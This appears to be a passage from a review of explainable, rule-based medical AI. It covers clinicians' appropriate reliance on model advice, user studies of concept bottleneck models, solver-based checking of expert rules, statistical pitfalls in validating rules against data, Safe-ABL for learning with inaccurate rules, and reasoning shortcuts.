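Researchers often ask people to rate how much they trust a model, but these ratings measure an attitude, which people can hold toward a bad model as well as a good one. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *MDEF-AI* distinguishes over-trust, which leads doctors to accept wrong advice, from under-trust, which leads them to dismiss correct advice. For this reason, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* repeats the argument that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible.

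*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured reliance by comparing dermatologists' decisions before and after they saw an AI's advice. When the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the original decision in 487 of 569 cases (86%). A doctor who relied on the AI perfectly would score 100% on both measures, while one who ignored it would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. These dermatologists therefore came close to ignoring the AI.

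Some studies measure only how often people agree with a model. This is weaker evidence, because a person may reach the same answer independently.

### How a familiar rule could help or mislead

Many medical AI systems explain a diagnosis by highlighting part of the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out that a highlight shows where a network found something important but not what it found. If the highlighted area contains both a sign of melanoma and a ruler, a doctor may assume that the network used the sign, even if it used the ruler. A named concept is easier to check, because a dermatologist who reads "white lines" can look for them in the image.

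A familiar rule would give the doctor something else to check. If a model diagnoses cancer and displays "IF spiculated THEN malignant", a radiologist can look for the spicules on the scan and judge whether the rule is sound. If the contour detector mistook a blood vessel for a spicule, the radiologist should be able to see the error.

Convincing explanations can also create unwarranted trust, a problem that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". A radiologist might agree with the rule and never look for the spicules. An exception, such as a benign spiculated nodule, could mislead even a careful radiologist, because the finding and the rule would both look right while the diagnosis was wrong. With a system like FLUENT, which only justifies a label, the radiologist would also be checking a rule that the classifier had not used.

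### Sorting emails and identifying sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs on 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items without learning which answers were right, and received one of four kinds of support:

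- no support
- the model's label
- the label and the concepts behind it
- the label and editable concepts, which the person could switch on or off to see whether the label changed.

Each model used six concepts. Time pressure in an email pointed to fraud, for example, and a striped chest pointed to a Savannah sparrow. The instructions explained which answer each concept supported but gave no rule for combining the concepts. The models combined them with a weighted sum.

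Bogani and colleagues gave each person ten items, chosen so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Someone who always copied the model would therefore have scored 80%.

| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of AI support significantly improved accuracy in the email study, but only the two that included concepts did so in the bird study. The groups with concepts did not differ significantly from the label-only group in either study, and they scored only two or three points higher than they would have by copying the AI's answers.

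The difference was larger on emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. The two groups did about equally well when the model was right. Concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice, which is what appropriate reliance requires. People with no support did about as well as those with fixed concepts on the emails that the model got wrong, so the concepts may mainly have offset the harm of seeing a wrong label.

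This evidence is limited because each person saw only two misclassified emails, from a pool of no more than six, and the difference barely reached significance (p = 0.047). The group with editable concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group on the same emails.

The bird study did not repeat the result. When the model was right, participants' accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with labels, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable ones. When it was wrong, no two groups differed significantly. Accuracy on those birds, calculated from the rounded averages, was roughly 70% without support, 55% with labels and 50% with fixed concepts. Bogani and colleagues report 60% for editable concepts. Fixed concepts therefore showed no sign of protecting people from the model's mistakes about birds.

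Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, which would make the AI support look less useful than it was.

### Correcting the concepts

People mostly used the editable concepts as intended. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. In the bird study, the figures were 33% and 5%. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did.

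Editing concepts was associated with better answers only for birds, where people were right 88% of the time after changing at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Differences between the two models may explain much of this contrast. Replacing the email model's detected concepts with the recorded values raised its accuracy on the full test set only from 92.3% to 93%, so correcting its concepts could hardly improve its labels. The same replacement raised the bird model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The email concepts were also more subjective. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study's items, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails.

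When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never edited, accuracy in the editable bird group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. Part of this difference may not come from editing, because people chose whether to edit, and those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that care explains the whole difference, since the same exclusion did not help in the email study. But care could matter more in an unfamiliar task such as telling two sparrows apart.

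Concepts had little effect on confidence or stated trust. People with editable concepts were more confident about birds than unaided people, with a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, but the groups did not differ on emails. Overall trust in the model was about the same with and without concepts in both studies. On one question, though, people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could outperform a human novice.

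That lower opinion may have been deserved. The email model's detector for requests to open an attachment found only 7% of them in the test set. But a visible mistake in a concept can also make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, each wrongly detected concept lowered by about 28% the odds that people who couldn't edit the concepts would accept a correct label. People who could edit them showed no such drop. The two groups differed significantly, but the estimate for each was very uncertain.

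### Dermatologists and melanoma

Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study used a model that contains a logical rule. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two established signs of the disease. The 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, saw the signs described in words and outlined on the image, but the explanations did not include the rule.

Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, saw the AI's diagnosis the second time, and saw both the diagnosis and the signs the third time. Accuracy here is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles.

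| Measure | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate. Adding the signs did not significantly improve their accuracy further, but it raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their stated trust in the AI by 18%. Measuring trust alone would therefore have made the explanations look successful.

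Agreement with wrong advice rose by almost five percentage points, as the persuasion objection predicts, though the increase was not statistically significant. Overall, the clinicians would have done better on average by following the model more often, because it was 81% accurate on its test set.

When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician tended to trust the AI more if it had found the same signs the clinician had found when working alone (correlation 0.23). Sensible checking or confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could explain this result.

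*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* studied ten clinicians who estimated the age of fetuses in ultrasound images. Adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance or stated trust, but their confidence rose. The paper raises the possibility that practice accounts for some of the increase, because all the clinicians saw the explanations last, when they were doing the task for the third time.

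A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small gain in accuracy from adding explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers did not measure confidence or trust.

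Several changes might explain why this study found a gain when the earlier one did not. The AI was more accurate and displayed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists had fewer questions to answer. The explanations again came second, so practice could also have contributed. In the new model, a separate output made the diagnosis, which matters for auditing because the displayed signs no longer determined it.

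The follow-up tracked where the dermatologists looked. They looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI, with or without explanations. With explanations, their eyes paused an average of 22.7 times per image when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. When the AI was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to the number of pauses.

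### When experts correct a concept model

Unlike the melanoma studies, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) let doctors change the model's findings. The 12 doctors, who had dermatology expertise, could adjust the concepts in a CBM with sliders. Half of the doctors also saw highlights on the image. Each doctor diagnosed ten skin lesions, on which the model was right 70% of the time.

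Seven of the 12 doctors made a total of 93 adjustments. These mostly made the concept values more accurate but generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. Koh and colleagues had found large gains when they simulated such corrections. Real doctors choose which concepts to correct, and a correction has little effect if that concept has little weight in the model.

The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 82% of the images where they left the concepts alone and 66% of those where they adjusted them. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting concepts brought trust closer to the model's true accuracy, while doctors who made no adjustments trusted it too much. A simpler explanation is that doctors may have adjusted the concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Since every doctor saw concepts, the study cannot show what the concepts added.

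Furby and colleagues' second study did include groups without concepts. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a model's advice. Concepts, such as the total value of a player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players adjust the concepts did not significantly raise it further, although players who adjusted them agreed with the model more.

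### Tests with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct way to test the persuasion objection is to include cases where the model is wrong and see whether people follow it. Few researchers have done this with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 found an improvement. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

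One of the studies that found harm included explanations based on decision trees, which people can read as IF-THEN rules. Clinicians still followed the model in 86% of the cases that were deliberately misclassified. Readable rules did not prevent over-reliance there, but this figure does not show whether they did better or worse than other explanations.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study with more encouraging results, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The paper also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find very reassuring.

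The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a benefit both tested systems designed to counter over-reliance. One system added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. A rule-based system could similarly show the best rule for "benign" beside the best rule for "malignant", which would make it harder for a doctor to accept either out of habit.

### The missing comparison

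None of these experiments compared a concept explanation with and without its rule, so evidence that concepts help people does not show that rules help too. Bogani and colleagues showed concepts and the answer each one supported, Chanda and colleagues showed signs and image regions, and Furby and colleagues showed concept values, in some cases with highlights. The experts who rated NeRD's texts read findings that rules had selected, but not the rules themselves. Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed included rule-based explanations of any kind.

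A suitable experiment would give every doctor the same diagnoses and concepts, and show the rule to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. It would include two kinds of wrong diagnosis. In the first, the detector would report spicules that are not there, and the rule might help by directing the doctor's attention to the finding the diagnosis depends on. In the second, the nodule would be spiculated but benign, and the rule might make the doctor more willing to accept the mistake. An average over both kinds could hide a benefit in one and harm in the other.

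## How can an expert's rule be checked against data?

Before developers build a rule into a model, or show it to a doctor beside a diagnosis, they need to know how often it is right. They can first check, without patient data, whether the rules contradict each other. Then they have to compare each rule with real cases. This comparison can mislead if few cases meet the rule's antecedent, if a detector or an annotator recorded the concepts wrongly, or if the person who labelled the cases already believed the rule.

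### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose one expert writes "IF necrosis THEN malignant" and another writes "IF necrosis THEN benign". Both rules hold for every nodule without necrosis, so they can be satisfied together. But together they rule out all six states with necrosis and leave only the six homogeneous ones. A model with a hard output layer would give necrosis a probability of 0 on every scan. The developers would get no warning, because every output would satisfy both rules.

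A satisfiability solver (SAT solver) can find such conflicts. It takes a set of clauses and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. Given only these two rules, it would find a solution, a nodule without necrosis, so the developers must also run it with each rule's antecedent added as a clause. With "necrosis" added, one rule forces the diagnosis to be malignant and the other forces it to be benign, so the solver proves that no solution exists.

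Some conflicts affect only part of an antecedent. "IF spiculated THEN malignant" and "IF homogeneous THEN benign" both pass the test above, because a nodule can be spiculated and necrotic, or smooth and homogeneous. The conflict appears only when the solver must satisfy both antecedents at once. A hard model with these rules would have to treat every spiculated nodule as necrotic. In the made-up table of ten nodules from Utkin and colleagues, the largest group has four nodules that are spiculated, homogeneous and malignant, and the model could not represent any of them.

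*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes solver checks for conflicts and several other faults. The solver also needs background knowledge, such as that a contour cannot be both smooth and spiculated. Without it, the solver would report conflicts in nodules that cannot exist.

| Fault | Question for the solver | Fault exists if the answer is | Example |
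|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between two rules | Can a case meet both antecedents, although the rules give different labels? | yes | "IF spiculated THEN malignant" and "IF homogeneous THEN benign" |
| Redundant rule | Can a case meet this antecedent and no other antecedent with the same label? | no | "IF spiculated AND necrosis THEN malignant", beside "IF spiculated THEN malignant" |
| Condition implied by the rest of its rule | Can a case meet the other conditions and fail this one? | no | "NOT smooth" in "IF spiculated AND NOT smooth THEN malignant" |
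| Condition made unnecessary by another rule | Can such a case also escape every other rule with the same label? | no | "homogeneous" in "IF spiculated AND homogeneous THEN malignant", beside "IF necrosis THEN malignant" |
| Gap | Can a case meet no antecedent at all? | yes | a sweat bee without pollen, under the bee rules of Mirhaji and colleagues |

Checking rules in pairs is enough when every rule ends in a label. If some rules end in other concepts, a conflict may involve three or more rules, as with the earlier rules about a, b and c, so the solver has to check the whole rule set at once.

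A redundant condition does not change which states a hard model allows, but it can mislead a reader. A radiologist who sees "spiculated AND homogeneous" may think the homogeneous interior counted towards the diagnosis. Siala and colleagues prove that if no rules conflict and no conditions are redundant, the conditions of the rule that applies are a minimal sufficient reason for the prediction. This means they guarantee the label whatever the other findings are, and removing any one of them would lose that guarantee. Otherwise, finding a minimal reason can take a lot of computation.

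These checks are easy to get wrong by hand. In a worked example with four rules about people, the paper calls one rule redundant, but it is the only rule that covers someone with a salary, a weight above 90, a size other than 140 and a colour other than blue.

Siala and colleagues also checked rules that software had learned from public datasets. The tool Orange produced 175 rules per set on average, and about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions conflicted. For Boomer, the figure was 99%, but Boomer is designed to use overlapping rules because it adds up their contributions. Decision trees avoid conflicts because each case follows a single path. Even so, at least 175 of 196 classification trees built with the scikit-learn library contained conditions that other rules made unnecessary, and about a third of the conditions in those trees were unnecessary. These figures do not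 predict how often expert rules conflict, because experts usually write far fewer rules. However, finding every conflict in an Orange set took 76 seconds on average, which suggests that a solver could check an expert's list quickly.

### Truth, coverage and confidence

Rules that agree with each other can still all be wrong. In Utkin and colleagues' table, four of the ten nodules are grainy, and two of those four are benign. The rule "IF grainy THEN malignant" is true for eight of the ten nodules, but six of those eight are not grainy and satisfy the rule only because its antecedent is false, which logicians call vacuous truth.

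Two other numbers are more informative. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the antecedent, here 4/10. Confidence is the share of those cases that also meet the consequent, here 2/4. It measures the rule and has nothing to do with how sure anyone feels. The share of cases for which the rule is true follows from the two:

share true = 1 − coverage × (1 − confidence).

The table compares this rule with the spiculation rule in the 200 nodules of Deng and colleagues.

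| Rule | Coverage | Confidence | Malignant among all nodules | Rule true for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF grainy THEN malignant (10 made-up nodules) | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| IF spiculated THEN malignant (200 real nodules) | 47% | 66% | 44% | 84% |

In the made-up table, spicules raise the probability of malignancy from 44% to 66%, while a grainy contour lowers it from 60% to 50%. A grainy contour is therefore evidence against malignancy, although under the rule it indicates malignancy. The last column does not show this difference, since the rules look about equally good there.

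A rule that rarely applies can be true for almost all of the data and still give false conclusions whenever it is used. If 1% of nodules contain necrosis and all of those are benign, "IF necrosis THEN malignant" is true for 99% of nodules but wrong for every nodule with necrosis. *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (2018) gives an extreme example with a million objects, only one of which is rare. The rule "IF X is rare THEN Y is rare" holds for 99.9998% of all pairs, but applying it to the one rare object produces 999,999 conclusions, all false.

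### What an expert means by "usually"

A radiologist who says that spiculated nodules are usually malignant is describing confidence, the probability of malignancy given spicules. Software may instead treat that number as the probability that the whole rule is true. Utkin and colleagues interpret "IF F THEN G with probability π" this way, so π includes the cases where F is false and the rule is vacuously true. They leave a fuller treatment of uncertain rules to later work.

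Suppose the radiologist knows Deng and colleagues' results and enters 0.66 for the spiculation rule. Under Utkin and colleagues' interpretation, the rule would then be false for 34% of all nodules, or 68 of the 200. Those 68 would have to be spiculated and benign, so only 26 of the 94 spiculated nodules, or 28%, would be malignant. The radiologist meant 66%, and would have to enter 0.84 to express that.

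People also reverse a rule's condition and conclusion. "Malignant nodules are usually spiculated" is true of 62 of the 88 malignant nodules, or 70%, but we can't infer from it how many spiculated nodules are malignant. An interviewer can avoid both confusions by asking for a count, such as "Of 100 nodules with spicules, how many would turn out to be malignant?"

### How many cases are enough?

Only cases that meet the antecedent can reveal an exception. If the true exception rate is e, the chance of seeing no exceptions in n such cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest exception rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

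1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Applicable cases, all obeying the rule | Exception rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row applies to "IF smooth THEN benign" in the made-up table, where both smooth nodules are benign. Researchers would need about 6,000 nodules to reach the last row for a finding that occurs in 5% of them, because only about 300 would have the finding. The other 5,700 would satisfy the rule without testing it, since they lack the finding.

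Even a fairly large study leaves some doubt about a rule's confidence. In Deng and colleagues' study, 62 of 94 spiculated nodules were malignant, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 56% to 75% for that confidence.

Testing many rules on the same cases also risks accepting some that fit only by chance. A rule with a 6% exception rate has a 4.5% chance of showing no exceptions in 50 cases, so out of 100 such rules, four or five would look perfect. An expert who writes a rule after studying a dataset has in effect chosen it from many candidates, so the check needs cases the expert has not seen.

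### When the detector makes mistakes

A perfect rule can look inaccurate if a model, rather than a person, detects the antecedent. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nodules are spiculated and that all 50 are malignant, as are 10% of the other 950. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 45 of the spiculated nodules and wrongly flags 95 of the others.

| | Nodules | Flagged as spiculated | Flagged and malignant |
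|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Not spiculated | 950 | 95 | 9.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 54.5 |

Although the rule has no exceptions, only 54.5 of the 140 flagged nodules (39%) are malignant. The apparent exceptions are nodules without spicules that the detector flagged by mistake. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase the malignant share only to 41%, but raising its specificity to 99% would increase it to 84%. Specificity matters more here because false alarms outnumber correct flags when a finding is rare and the detector is only moderately specific.

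If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Let a be the true number of spiculated nodules and x the number that are both spiculated and malignant. There are 145 malignant nodules in total, so

0.9a + 0.1(1,000 − a) = 140 and 0.9x + 0.1(145 − x) = 54.5.

Both equations give 50, which means that all 50 spiculated nodules are malignant. However, the correction is sensitive to the specificity estimate. If the researchers used 91% instead of 90%, they would calculate a confidence of 83% for a rule that is always right.

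The correction also assumes that the detector makes the same errors on benign and malignant nodules. But a detector might respond to other signs of cancer. In the example, 95 nodules are malignant but not spiculated. If these were the detector's 95 false alarms, every flagged nodule would be malignant, and the rule would appear to hold perfectly even though two thirds of the flagged nodules were not spiculated. For these reasons, researchers should first test a rule on concepts that people have recorded.

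### When experts record different findings

People disagree about concepts too. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 CT scans used in many studies of lung nodules, at least one radiologist marked 2,669 lesions as nodules larger than 3 mm, but all four radiologists did so for only 928 of them (Fenimore, Armato and colleagues, 2011, *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*). Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a lesion is a nodule of this size, which radiologists decide before they consider its contour.

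The radiologists rated spiculation from 1 (none) to 5 (marked), so anyone who tests a yes-or-no rule must choose a cut-off. *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks* counts 3,091 spiculation ratings, which give very different coverage depending on that choice:

| Counts as spiculated | Ratings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 1,414 | 46% |
| 3 or higher | 886 | 29% |
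| 4 or higher | 480 | 16% |
| 5 only | 260 | 8% |

*Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) uses the most inclusive cut-off, a rating of 2 or higher, but a radiologist who writes a rule about spiculated nodules may mean only markedly spiculated ones. In one example from *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks*, three radiologists rated a nodule's spiculation 2 and the fourth rated it 5. All four ratings count as spiculated with a cut-off of 2, but only one does with a cut-off of 3.

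The records contain errors. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the collection, warns that five sites rated spiculation and lobulation inconsistently in about 100 of the first 399 cases. In March 2010 it also corrected its documentation of which way both scales run. Anyone who relied on the earlier documentation could have tested a rule about spiculated nodules on smooth ones.

Radiologists' agreement on spiculation varies between studies. Deng and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.61. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* used a version of kappa for several readers and reports 0.51 for spiculation and 0.27 for lobulation. *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator* reports a kappa of at least 0.80 for spiculation. A rule that looks reliable with one group of readers may therefore look less reliable with another.

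Kappa can be converted into the chance that a second reader confirms a first reader's positive finding. If both readers report the finding in a share p of cases, that chance is p + kappa × (1 − p). With a kappa of 0.61 and spicules in 47% of nodules, the chance is 79%. If spicules occur in only 5% of nodules, it falls to 63% at the same kappa. Rules about rare findings are therefore harder to check, because they apply to few cases and it is less certain which cases those are.

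Researchers can test a rule separately on each reader's labels and report the range of results. Using only the cases that all readers agree on would give cleaner labels but would remove the ambiguous nodules that a model will be used on in a clinic.

### When the labels already contain the rule

The label in LIDC-IDRI may also be an opinion. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) explains that each radiologist scored malignancy along with spiculation and seven other attributes, and reviewed those scores after seeing the others' anonymised annotations. Researchers often derive the diagnosis label from the malignancy scores. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022), for example, uses the median score for each nodule.

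A radiologist who believes that spicules indicate cancer will tend to give spiculated nodules a higher malignancy score. Checking "IF spiculated THEN malignant" against those scores measures how consistently radiologists apply the rule. If they always applied it, the rule's confidence would be 100%, even if tissue samples showed that a third of the spiculated nodules were benign, as in Deng and colleagues' study. Adding the rule to a model would also raise the model's measured accuracy, because the model would be copying how radiologists assigned the labels.

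Having scores from four radiologists does not remove this problem, because the radiologists may share the same training and beliefs. *Measuring interobserver disagreement in rating diagnostic characteristics of pulmonary nodule*, which covers 1,880 LIDC-IDRI nodules, reports that they disagreed more about malignancy (average disagreement score 0.21) than about spiculation (0.16).

An independent check needs diagnoses that do not depend on the finding in the rule. The Cancer Imaging Archive provides some diagnoses based on biopsy, surgery, two years without growth, or the disease's later course. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* could use only 113 patient cases with a definite diagnosis, out of a collection of 1,010 patients. If 5% of the nodules in those cases were marked as spiculated, only a few patients would be available to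 test the rule.

### Why a rule and the data disagree

Even with independent diagnoses, a conflict between the rule and the data does not show that the rule is wrong. The labels may contain errors, the rule may omit a concept, or the expert may have been thinking of different patients.

A second radiologist can check for wrong labels by rereading the scans without knowing the diagnosis or the rule. The reader should see cases that obey the rule as well as exceptions. Suppose a second reader would reject about a fifth of all positive findings, as the kappa of 0.61 implies. Rereading only Deng and colleagues' 32 exceptions would remove about seven of them and raise the rule's confidence from 66% to 71%, but only because errors among the cases that obey the rule were left uncorrected.

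If rereading confirms the exceptions, they may have something in common. For example, most of the benign spiculated nodules may belong to patients who recently had a lung infection. The expert could then add "AND NOT recent infection" to the rule's antecedent. However, comparing 32 exceptions on dozens of properties will probably reveal one they share by chance, so the revised rule needs testing on new patients.

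A change of population can reduce confidence dramatically even if spicules look the same everywhere. In Deng and colleagues' study, 70% of malignant nodules and 29% of benign ones were spiculated, and 44% of all the nodules were malignant. All of them had a tissue diagnosis, so doctors had presumably found them suspicious enough to sample. In a screening programme where 5% of nodules are malignant, the same percentages would give

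(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.29) = 11%.

The rule's confidence would fall from 66% to 11% without any change in the biology or in how scans are read. Spiculation ratings also vary between collections. *Tri-Reader* (2026) reports a mean rating of 1.32 for nodules in the LNDbv4 collection, compared with 1.98 for the LIDC-IDRI ratings cited above. Different patients, different readers or both could explain the gap. A developer can look for such effects by calculating confidence separately for each hospital. The developer may then need a rule whose strength varies with the population, which DeepCTRL allows.

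If none of these explanations fits, the rule itself is probably too strong. The expert can replace it with a probability or delete it.

Software can help find conflicts between an expert's rules and the data. *Π-NeSy* (2025) connects a neural network to rules whose parameters are degrees of possibility. It can learn those parameters from training data and compare them with the values an expert set. It can also assess how reliable a training case is, given the rules. A mismatch shows developers where to look, but they still have to determine whether the rule or the case is wrong.

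### Learning with rules that may be wrong

Some methods judge the rules during training instead. One line of work starts from abductive learning, in which a system reasons backwards from a label to the concept values that could explain it. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the basic loop:

1. The network predicts the concepts for a training case.
2. A reasoning program checks whether those concepts and the rules lead to the recorded label.
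3. If they do not, the program finds the most probable concept values that would.
4. The network trains on the revised values, and the loop repeats.

A wrong rule can damage the concept detector in this loop. Suppose a nodule is spiculated and benign, and the system must obey "IF spiculated THEN malignant". The program will change "spiculated" to "not spiculated", and the network will learn to miss real spicules. Several sets of concept values may also explain the same label, and a wrong choice can reinforce itself in later rounds. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) points out that better optimisation cannot repair a bad rule.

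*Safe Abductive Learning in the Presence of Inaccurate Rules* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents Safe-ABL, a method for handling rules that may be wrong. The user divides the rules into trusted and doubtful ones. Trusted rules must always hold. Each doubtful rule gets a weight ω between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the rule is used in the reasoning. All weights start at 0.5.

For each training case, Safe-ABL considers the combinations of concept values that fit the label and the trusted rules. It scores a combination by the chance that at least one compatible doubtful rule takes part:

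score = 1 − product of (1 − ω) over all doubtful rules that the combination does not contradict.

If two doubtful rules each have a weight of 0.5, a combination scores 0.75 if it is compatible with both, 0.5 if it is compatible with only one, and 0 if it contradicts both. Safe-ABL rescales these scores into probabilities and compares them with the network's probabilities for the same combinations. Training adjusts the network and the rule weights together to bring the two sets of probabilities closer. At the end, the method treats rules with a weight of at least 0.5 as accurate.

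Yang and colleagues tested rule checking on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum. They gave the system four candidate rules (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), of which only addition was correct. The wrong rules sometimes gave the right answer by coincidence, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. A harder version used pairs of two-digit numbers, with addition and multiplication as the candidate rules.

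| Method | Accuracy, single digits | Accuracy, two-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Network without rules | 96.8% | 60.5% |
| Logic tensor networks | 79.0% | 53.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 21.8% | 48.3% |
| Abductive learning | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Abductive learning with similarity | 86.4% | 57.1% |
| Safe-ABL | 99.0% | 98.1% |

All four older rule-based methods did worse than the network without rules, even though Yang and colleagues inflated their scores by giving them the correct rule for the test. Training with the wrong rules had already harmed their performance.

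In a second experiment, the network classified pictures of finished games of noughts and crosses by whether x had won. Each doubtful rule listed three squares as a win. Eight rules were correct, and Yang and colleagues added as many as 60 wrong ones at random. Safe-ABL stayed accurate throughout, while logic tensor networks and abductive learning with similarity became less accurate than the network without rules.

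Random mistakes in a rule are probably easier to detect than an expert's mistakes. A random set of three squares will conflict with many recorded games, whereas a medical rule with a few exceptions agrees with most cases. Safe-ABL's score also counts a combination as compatible with a rule if the rule's antecedent is false, so combinations that the rule doesn't apply to can raise a doubtful rule's score.

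The third test, which was closer to real use, involved identifying the points in dispute in Chinese legal pleadings, using 1,000 labelled sentences, 2,000 unlabelled ones and 166 legal rules. Nobody knew which rules were accurate. One rule treated alimony and adoption disputes as always occurring together. Micro-F1, which pools all the predictions, rose from 69.7 without rules to 70.7 with Safe-ABL. Macro-F1, which gives each type of dispute equal weight, rose from 64.4 to 66.1. Over five runs, the macro-F1 scores had standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.3, so the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. An older abductive method that treated every rule as accurate reached a micro-F1 of 70.5 and a macro-F1 of 64.2.

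Learned weights depend on the quality of the training data. If people used a rule to assign the labels, training will probably raise its weight. If the network identifies a concept incorrectly, training can also give a high weight to a rule that fits those errors. Yang and colleagues assume that the network recognises the concepts fairly well when training begins.

Later systems have learned weights for rules or tested rules one at a time. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which models how students learn, adjusts the influence of each supplied rule during training and compares the result with an identical network without rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026), which predicts what will happen next in an environment, derives candidate rules from a model's mistakes and accepts each one only if it improves accuracy on a separate development set. If a rule fails, a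 language model can try to revise it up to three times.

This kind of acceptance test is simple, but it can reject good rules about rare findings. Suppose a rule applies to 5% of patients and corrects the diagnosis in a fifth of them. In a development set of 200 patients, it would correct two diagnoses, and two unlucky exceptions would be enough to reject it.

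## Can a model obey every rule and still misread the concepts?

A model can predict every label correctly, obey every rule and still be wrong about every concept. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two findings, a and b, is present ("a or b but not both"). The training cases come with labels but no record of the findings, so the detectors learn only from the labels and the rule. A pair of detectors that always reports the opposite of the truth would fit the training data perfectly:

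| True a | True b | Reported a | Reported b | Label from true values | Label from reported values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | negative | negative |
| no | yes | yes | no | positive | positive |
| yes | no | no | yes | positive | positive |
| yes | yes | no | no | negative | negative |

Label accuracy is 100% and concept accuracy is 0%.

The same can happen with the rule "malignant IF AND ONLY IF spiculated OR necrotic". If the spiculation detector responds to necrosis and the necrosis detector responds to spicules, every diagnosis stays the same, because OR gives the same result in either order. Both cases are reasoning shortcuts, which *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces to symmetries in the rules.

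The error causes harm when someone uses the concepts. Take a spiculated nodule without necrosis. A model that has swapped the two concepts detects necrosis and no spicules, and still correctly predicts "malignant". A radiologist who sees no necrosis corrects that value. With neither finding left, the model changes its correct diagnosis to "benign".

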